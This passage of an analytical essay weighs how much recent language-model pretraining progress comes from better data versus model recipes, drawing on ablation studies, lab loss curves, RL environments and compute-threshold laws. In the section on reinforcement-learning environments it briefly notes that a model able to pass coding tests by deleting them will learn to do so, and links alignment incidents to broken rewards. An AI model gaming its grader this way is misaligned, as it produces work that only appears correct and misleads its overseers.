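If labor and compute are given equal weight, doubling the rate with compute fixed takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The equal weights are an assumption, and compute probably counts for more in data research, where ideas for filters are easy to come up with but each one needs a training run. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates that AI may already have the same effect as making Anthropic's researchers ten times faster. Choosing experiments better helps in the same way as more compute, so if the multiplier of 2.3 carried over to a lab, it would raise the rate by a factor of √2.3, or about 1.5.

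Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Testing data on large models could still become a bottleneck. Training a model with 1 percent of the compute of a 10²⁷-FLOP run uses as much as training about 17,000 of the 1-billion-parameter models above. Ardalani and colleagues recommend testing data at close to the final scale, where even a frontier lab has enough compute for only a few trials. Agents can run thousands of trials only with small models, whose results are the least reliable guide to a frontier run.

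Deciding what to measure is a harder problem for AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in some tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four such tasks the drop isn't statistically significant. People also do better on tests of broader research judgment, though none of these tests is specific to data. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 was right 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research that agents proposed from papers available in 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The agents got the broad directions right but did much worse on specific approaches.

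Hugging Face used this kind of judgment when it kept the tables in FinePDFs even though they lowered benchmark scores. An agent told to maximize the average score would have deleted them.

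## How much of pretraining progress comes from data

Most experiments described so far compare one filter, mixture or rewriting method with another. To measure how much recent progress came from data, researchers have to add up the gains from better corpora over several years and compare them with the gains from better model recipes. The best-known estimate of pretraining progress doesn't separate the two.

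### An estimate that includes both data and algorithms

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Researchers had tested all of these models on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. The team then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and training tokens both become more effective every year:

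L = A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Y is the number of years since a chosen starting date. If a is 0.5, one parameter does as much as 1.65 parameters did a year earlier. b is the corresponding rate for tokens. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, compute efficiency grows at the rate a + b.

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, though no two models in the collection differ by that much. The compute developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more than efficiency did.

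The gain of 22,000, usually called algorithmic progress, is all the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. If a newer model needs less text to reach the same loss, the text may be better or the model may learn more from it, and Ho and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish the two. In their fit, most of the gain comes from more effective tokens rather than more effective parameters, which is what better data would produce. But in his review of this research for Epoch AI, Ho calls that result weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed it.

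The overall rate is uncertain too. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that if they don't, the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

### What changes in model design explain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the factor of 22,000 to particular inventions. They started with a modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced its parts one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

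The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A newer optimizer gave 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network most language models used before 2017. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, produced a gain of only 7.9.

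The researchers then trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage over the LSTM should be much larger in a large run. Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, gives these gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
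| From the 2020 scaling law to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All other changes | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

Because these gains multiply, we measure their shares on a logarithmic scale, where a 100-fold gain counts as twice a 10-fold gain. On that scale, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total. The second is hard to classify because it led developers to use smaller models and more text, which is a decision about the amount of data, not its quality.

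That leaves a gap of a factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. If better data filled the entire gap, it would account for about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as only one possible explanation, along with better tokenizers, smaller inventions they didn't test and errors in their own extrapolation. They trained every model on C4, so their experiments don't measure the effect of better data. From other papers, they estimate that better data has given at most a threefold gain, and they call that figure highly uncertain.

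The extrapolation could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. Even with the curves still matching the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total would be 485 if the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger. The lower total would leave a gap of 45 to explain, and the higher one would leave none. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930.

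Both papers also measure progress by loss, so their estimates could miss much of what data work has achieved. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a filter can improve a model's answers to science questions while making the model worse at predicting text.

### The argument that it is mostly data

Central estimates of pretraining progress in Epoch AI's review range from 3x to 16x a year. Ho's own guess, which includes post-training, is about 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in model design could explain such a gap, because the two designs are not very different.

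Beren Millidge argued in August 2025 that few recent inventions in model design have had a large effect, and that better data has mattered much more. His clearest example compares Qwen 3 with Llama 2. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen 3 is far better, and he attributes almost all of the difference to its training text. He also thinks that a model the size of GPT-4 would do much worse on every benchmark if it were trained on a larger amount of the kind of text used for GPT-3. Since nobody has released such a model, people tend to credit scale with gains that came from data.

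The Qwen 3 example does not isolate the effect of data quality. Its corpus is larger as well as better, so a Qwen 3 model has used more training compute than a Llama 2 model of the same size. Millidge also says that by better data he mostly means data closer to the tasks that developers test. He expects Llama 2 to answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen 3 does. His claim is therefore about the data's value for those tasks, and it rests more on his experience in the field than on measurements.

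Ho accepts part of the argument. In the year before his review, models improved without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than design changes that help only at larger scale. But some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude models trained on other models' output, and Ho isn't convinced that either explanation accounts for all the progress.

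Millidge suggested testing this directly by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on 2022 data and again on 2025 data, with the same compute each time. He said he would bet on the data. A proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers look for funding, describes a similar experiment meant to find how much of the 22,000 came from data.

### Training old and new recipes on old and new corpora

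In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest is Ultra-FineWeb.

The researchers trained models at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. Losses on different corpora can't be compared, so they compared the models by their OLMES score, an average over ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They reported each gain as a compute multiplier.

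The table shows the results at the largest budget. The figures for six years follow from the yearly ones, apart from small rounding differences.

| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Corpus only | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 | about 15 |

The gain from data was therefore 3.2 times the gain from models. This ratio makes data look more dominant than it was, because the gains multiply. On a logarithmic scale, data's share is

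log 12.0 / (log 12.0 + log 3.7) ≈ 0.66

or about two-thirds.

Millidge would have won his bet, but the total gain is surprisingly small. Ho and colleagues' estimate of nearly threefold progress a year implies a gain of several hundredfold over six years, while this experiment found a 15-fold gain. The researchers attribute the difference to several causes, including the choice of tests and improvements that work only at larger scale.

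### Gains that don't multiply

If the two gains were independent, adopting both the new recipe and the new corpus would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured gain from both is only 15. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The one-standard-deviation error bars on the combined gain run from about 11 to 20, and even the low ends of the two separate gains multiply to about 26.

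Data's share of the gain depends on which change comes first. Starting from the 2019 recipe and corpus, switching to the new corpus gives a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only 1.25 (15/12), so data accounts for 92 percent of the total gain. If the new recipe comes first, it gives a 3.7-fold gain, and the new corpus then multiplies that by about 4, so data accounts for 52 percent.

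The Manifund proposal suggests using a Shapley decomposition in such cases, a standard method that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here that gives data a 72 percent share. The average is a fair convention, but the two orders describe different situations. For a lab that already had a 2025 corpus, the 2025 recipe added very little at this scale.

The researchers nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and modeled each score as the sum of a number for the recipe and a number for the corpus. These sums accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

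Both findings can be true, because the score gains from two improvements can add up without their compute savings multiplying. Suppose ten times the compute raises the score by 4 points on an old corpus and by 8 points on a new one, and a new recipe adds 2 points on either corpus. On the old corpus, those 2 points are equivalent to using 10^(2/4), or 3.2, times the compute. On the new corpus, where extra compute raises the score faster, they are equivalent to only 10^(2/8), or 1.8, times.

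The remaining 12 percent includes noise, because the researchers trained each combination only once. It also includes any real interactions, in which a recipe works better with some corpora than with others. Such interactions would affect the comparison between the oldest and newest pairs more than they would affect the average over all 49.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall among changes to the model alone. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, but they measured a combined gain of 7.9. For four changes made to the Transformer after 2017, the product was 3.55 and the combined gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a single old part does worse in a modern model than it did among the old parts it was designed to work with, which makes replacing it look more valuable than it was. Estimates of progress that multiply many separate gains are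 therefore probably too high, whether the gains come from data or from models.

### Tests that favor the newer corpora

The choice of tests probably favored data over model recipes. Developers chose the filters for corpora such as Ultra-FineWeb by running benchmarks, most of which consist of short questions like those in OLMES. Model recipes are designed to lower loss and keep training stable, which helps with any text.

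How well a corpus ranks depends partly on the tests used. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include medical papers, patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText. The researchers think most of these sources do little to help a model answer easy questions in ordinary English. The Pile might well have beaten OpenWebText on a benchmark for programming or medicine.

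In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 pretrained models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and both gaps shrank to half a point.

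Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models mainly had more practice at the kind of task in the test. In some cases developers had added instructions or question-and-answer text to the corpus. In others they had chosen the corpus by benchmark score, which the researchers count as an indirect way of giving the model the same practice. The researchers don't regard this as cheating, but it means that a developer could get part of the measured gain from a short round of fine-tuning.

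A second experiment supports this. ARC and HellaSwag usually test which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without listing the choices. In that format, newer models had no clear advantage at equal compute. When the team rewrote the same questions with lettered choices, as in MMLU, the newer models led by a wide margin.

If newer models are hardly more efficient than older ones after equal fine-tuning, little progress on these tests is left to credit to either data or model design. The two groups of models are only a few years apart, though, and the fine-tuning covered only a few kinds of task. The 2026 experiment did not include this fine-tuning, so nobody knows how much of its gain of 12 would remain afterward.

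### What could change at larger scale

The largest runs in the 2026 experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about a hundred-millionth of the compute of the largest current runs. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues with unfiltered text suggest that filtering matters less as runs grow. The size of the corpus, however, matters more as they grow.

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs needs about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText is large enough. A run of 10²³ FLOPs needs about 580 billion tokens, or 64 passes over OpenWebText. Most of those passes would add almost nothing, and any of the large web corpora released since would do far better just because it has more text. The gain of 12 includes almost none of this advantage from size.

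The experiment leaves out much of what model designers have worked on. Large runs can fail in ways that small ones seldom do. The loss may suddenly shoot up, or the chips may run out of memory. A compute multiplier can't measure the value of preventing these failures, because a failed run never reaches the target score, however much compute the developer adds. The researchers saw a mild case when their version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable on the Pile. They think model design may have contributed most by making larger runs possible, and they warn against concluding that it mattered less than data.

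Some design changes also save more compute as models grow. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the network's many separate parts, so the model can have far more parameters for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed this doubles efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with much larger estimates, one of 7 times at 10²² FLOPs and one of 20 times at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the advantage grows with compute. OLMo 2, the newest recipe in the 2026 experiment, is an ordinary dense model, so the gain of 3.7 includes nothing from mixture-of-experts.

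The starting year also matters. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the experiment excludes the gain from that invention, which accounts for 72 percent of Gundlach and colleagues' total on a logarithmic scale. A similar experiment starting with a 2016 LSTM would probably give model design a much larger share. This explains much of the difference between the two results. Over the whole period since 2012, one change in architecture may well outweigh everything else, while most of the gain since 2019, at least in small models, has come from data.

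Two more omissions affect the balance. The researchers tuned mainly the learning rate and used the same batch size throughout, so some recipes may have done worse than they could have. They expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars. They also didn't test synthetic text, text written by experts or other new sources. Most of their corpora are different selections from Common Crawl, and the gains that others have reported from rewriting pages would be in addition to the 12.

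### Contests that hold the data fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a separate estimate of what better training recipes can do for small models. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on text from FineWeb. Everyone uses the same data and eight H100 chips, and the fastest run wins. Contestants publish code and training curves with each record.

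An analysis of these records, which used AI models to estimate each entry's compute, found that efficiency at this scale has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. Six years at that rate gives a gain of about 17-fold, which is larger than the 2026 experiment's gains of 3.7-fold from recipes and 12-fold from data.

The contest probably overstates the gains in larger models. Contestants tune everything for one small model and one target loss, and the contest's founder has said that some of their changes probably won't work at larger scale. The recipes in the 2026 experiment, by contrast, came from developers who had much larger models in mind. Even so, the contest shows that 3.7 is far from the limit for small models. The 3.7 figure measures how much the published recipes improved, and a team focused on small models could have done much better with the same data.

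The same analysis roughly estimates the gain from data quality alone at 2 to 4 times. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who has rebuilt GPT-2 several times, matched the largest GPT-2's score on HellaSwag with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. He estimates that the original was trained on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats. Matching the smallest GPT-2 took about a tenth of the original's tokens. But OpenAI had probably trained on the same pages about ten times, while Karpathy used fresh text, so part of the reduction came from having more pages. OpenAI published few details of GPT-2's training, so these figures could be well off.

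Karpathy's later project, nanochat, trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The original cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests how the saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Better architecture and optimizer | 5 |
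| More efficient use of the chips | 2.5 |

Excluding hardware, the saving is a factor of 100, and data accounts for 45 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. These factors are guesses. The post's author has no experience of training language models and offers the split only to check that the numbers could fit together. Data's share also depends on what else is in the total. If the total includes only data, architecture and optimizer, data's share rises to 56 percent under the same guesses.

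### Comparing models that developers have released

Researchers can also look for the effect of data in existing models, without training new ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studis 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer.

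Progress shared by all developers between the first and last periods, less than two years apart, was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Some differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. The textbook-style text used to train Microsoft's phi models is a natural explanation for its lead. But the calculation leaves out the compute used to write that text, and textbook exercises are good practice for an exam like MMLU-Pro. The differences between developers also reflect fine-tuning methods and engineering skill.

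Among the best models, compute mattered more than all of this. The top model in the last period, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model in the first, Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. How the rest divides between data and model design matters more to developers of smaller models, who have to get more performance out of less compute.

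*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) looked at data and architecture separately, using the design and training text of 92 open models released between 2019 and 2024. Because few developers release their full corpus, the team supplemented the developers' descriptions by having every model write thousands of passages from an empty prompt and classifying the results. They assumed that a model tends to produce the kinds of text it was trained on. For models with a known corpus, this method gave a good estimate of how much of the training text came from the web.

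The team then tried to predict benchmark scores, first from model size and number of tokens alone, and then with details of architecture and data added. The extra details reduced the average error on every benchmark, by between 3 percent on a mathematics test and 28 percent on LAMBADA. Apart from size, the most useful details were mostly about data, especially the share of code. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25 percent code did better at programming and worse on language tests, and a share of 15 to 25 percent seemed a reasonable compromise. The type of normalization and the method of encoding word order mattered in a few cases, but less.

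Liu and colleagues checked the pattern for code by training 460-million-parameter models on mixtures with different amounts of code, and the results mostly agreed with it. They ran no similar check for architecture. Their main evidence is a comparison of existing models, whose developers often changed several things at once, so it can suggest causes but not establish them.

The comparison also favors data because all 92 models in it are dense Transformers. Developers publish good architectures and others soon copy them, so the models in such a sample differ little in design, while their corpora differ a great deal. The switch to Transformers can't explain any difference among these models, even if it was the largest single improvement of the period. Such comparisons are better at showing why one current model beats another than why both are better than the models of 2016.

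## What frontier labs' own figures show

Frontier labs rarely publish anything about their pretraining, so small experiments and released models reveal little about the largest runs. In late 2026, two of these labs published several years of loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress and acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

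### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI tests every model in its series on the same held-out text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models have gone below 0.8. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47 percent.

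Most of the fall in loss came at the two ends of the period. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

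*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 by this measure, although almost three years separate them. It also notes that the published figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o to its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so this change could distort the comparison.

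If the new tokenizer needed 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would represent an improvement of about 0.05. That improvement, spread over the years before 2026, would nearly double the early rate and reduce the sevenfold speedup to about fourfold. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artifact. The blog's author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI itself says the held-out set is small.

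### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.225, so the rate since April is about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. Much of the difference comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's speedup less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

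The lower numbers don't mean that Anthropic's models predict text better, because the two labs test on different text and Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, the one that divides it into 130 tokens has a loss of 0.77 per token and the one that divides it into 180 tokens has a loss of 0.56.

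Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a later clarification that these figures include reinforcement learning. They are surprisingly low compared with the estimate of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. But "most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more.

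### What the curves can show about data

According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan attributes the low figure to algorithmic progress fast enough to account for most of the growth in capability. If so, efficiency gains at the frontier have been very large. But "algorithmic progress" usually includes better data, and neither lab says how much of its gain came from the training data and how much from the model's design and training method.

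Even the total gain is hard to work out from a loss curve. Under the Chinchilla law, if a developer always divides compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the loss above the floor E shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.154. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would then take an increase in effective compute (actual compute times efficiency) of

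((0.91 − E) / (0.761 − E))^6.5

Nobody outside OpenAI knows E for this code. The increase is about 3-fold if E is 0, 19-fold if it is 0.5, and about 71-fold if it is 0.6. The exponents come from DeepMind's experiments and may not suit code. Some of the increase comes from more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would at least separate compute from efficiency.

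The choice of test text also makes it harder to draw conclusions about data quality. A model can get better at predicting OpenAI's code because it learns more from each token, or because its training text is more similar to that code. A lab that doubled the share of code in its mixture would probably lower this loss even if the model became worse at history or law. Newer training text could also lower it. If the held-out files use a programming library from 2025, a model trained on text that ends in 2023 has to guess the library's function names, while a newer model may have seen them thousands of times.

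OpenAI's curve compares models trained on different text by their loss on a fixed text, so it can't distinguish a better corpus from one that is closer to the test. Patel and Han avoided this measure for that reason in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the controlled experiment that found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes. The problem is no great fault in a measure of overall progress, and some of the improvement in fit is real improvement for a company whose customers write code. Raschka expects some future gains to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix.

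Some evidence suggests that the choice of code matters less than one might fear. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models and got similar results whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other pretraining data. However, closed labs may have shifted their mixtures toward code more than the developers of those models did.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

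The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of research. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described the model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research in one model, and then scaled up quickly with chips it already had. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another large run of three to four months.

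gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, only that other explanations have to beat it. Anthropic's curve gives it some support. A backlog at one company should produce a sharp bend in that company's loss and a weaker one elsewhere, and this is roughly what the two curves show. It would also mean that the sevenfold rate is temporary, because a lab can use up a backlog only once.

A jump in compute could have had a similar effect at Anthropic. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Mythos's strong results might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. McCandlish's statement makes this less likely to explain the whole year, since most of the 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ FLOPs, but Mythos itself may be one of the exceptions.

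The most discussed explanation is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. In its assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration there. Pachocki's forecast suggests that AI's largest effects on pretraining are still to come. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could arrive as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

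Better data could be part of any of these explanations. Two years of delayed research would presumably include new filters, mixtures and synthetic text along with changes to the model, and a larger run needs a larger corpus. When one model combines all these changes, even the lab may not know how much each contributed to the gain unless it ran ablations at close to full size.

### Gains outside pretraining

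Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds afterward, so the table also gives scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company. The ECI scores slightly favor Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

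| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

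Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored 12 points lower. The main difference among the OpenAI models is that o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

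From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by about 49 points. The first 22 points, or 45 percent of the gain, came with almost no change in pretraining loss. The other 27 came while pretraining loss was falling and reinforcement learning kept improving, so the share of the gain that came from outside pretraining is probably higher than 45 percent.

Two other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Ivanov estimated how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when the perplexity of the base model (the model after pretraining) stays fixed. Their scores rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. He isn't sure this holds for closed models.

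Capability scores did not accelerate in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster. If lower loss were the main source of capability, the scores should show an obvious acceleration too. In a research note described by Techkoll, METR proposes that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as long chains of reasoning. That skill can raise scores when loss hardly changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their capability comes from this skill and how much from lower loss. Fast gains from reinforcement learning may have been followed by fast gains from pretraining, with total capability rising steadily. METR presents this only as a possible explanation.

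nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), makes a related argument about the labs' separate trends. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps each lab sped up once, when its large-scale reinforcement learning began to work, and Anthropic simply got there later. If so, Anthropic's recent acceleration may owe less to AI-assisted research, or to pretraining, than many people assume.

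Pretraining still matters, because reinforcement learning works by rewarding things the pretrained model can already do at least occasionally. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Training methods don't account for all the gains from reinforcement learning either. The model also needs tasks to practice on, which developers build as environments, each with a problem, some tools and a way to grade the result. In a coding environment, the problem might be a program with a bug and the grader a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so if the model can pass by deleting the tests, it will learn to do that.

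Someone therefore has to choose problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, write graders that accept only real solutions, and cover enough kinds of work that the skill carries over. This is similar to selecting pretraining documents, except that a bad environment can do more harm than a bad web page. Anthropic runs thousands of these environments. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks intense training can amplify a single flaw in a reward, and that he links some recent alignment incidents to broken environments. So an unknown part of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes from data work, even though the pretraining text had little to do with it.

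### Laws that count training compute

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models, which must meet safety requirements, as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, even counting reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOPs in a single run.

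Better data is one reason such a compute threshold goes out of date. With a new corpus that has a compute multiplier of 3, a developer can match a run of just under 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs using just under 10²⁶, which falls below the threshold. When the corpus is public, every developer gets the same reduction. A rule that covers only the final run also omits the compute spent on experiments and on generating synthetic text. Kaplan says these uses are why compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

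Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. That would cover many more current models, but not for long if efficiency keeps improving. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, with the compute needed for a given loss halving every 8.4 months, efficiency gains would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years and four months. backslashN worries about a more serious consequence for international agreements, many of which rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Such agreements work only while dangerous models need more compute than an unmonitored cluster can supply.

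Pachocki proposes that developers instead agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which would count efficiency gains from any source. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, though o3 was the more capable model. It would also be easy to evade, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. Kaplan's examples of how to evade it include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training and letting the test text drift away from the training text in format. A lab could also hold back its best code data until after pretraining, which would raise its measured loss but might barely weaken the finished model.

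## Who does the data work and what it costs

Frontier labs publish very little about the people who prepare their training text. Open projects describe the daily work in more detail, a copyright case has revealed how Anthropic obtained its books, and leaked accounts give some idea of the cost.

### Inside a data team

Much of data work is reading examples. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy advised people to spend hours looking through thousands of them before writing any model code. He had found duplicates and corrupted images and labels this way. Nobody can read more than a tiny sample of a corpus of trillions of tokens, so data teams also measure things like how much text each site supplies. Hugging Face found the horse-racing records in its PDF corpus by looking at the top sources.

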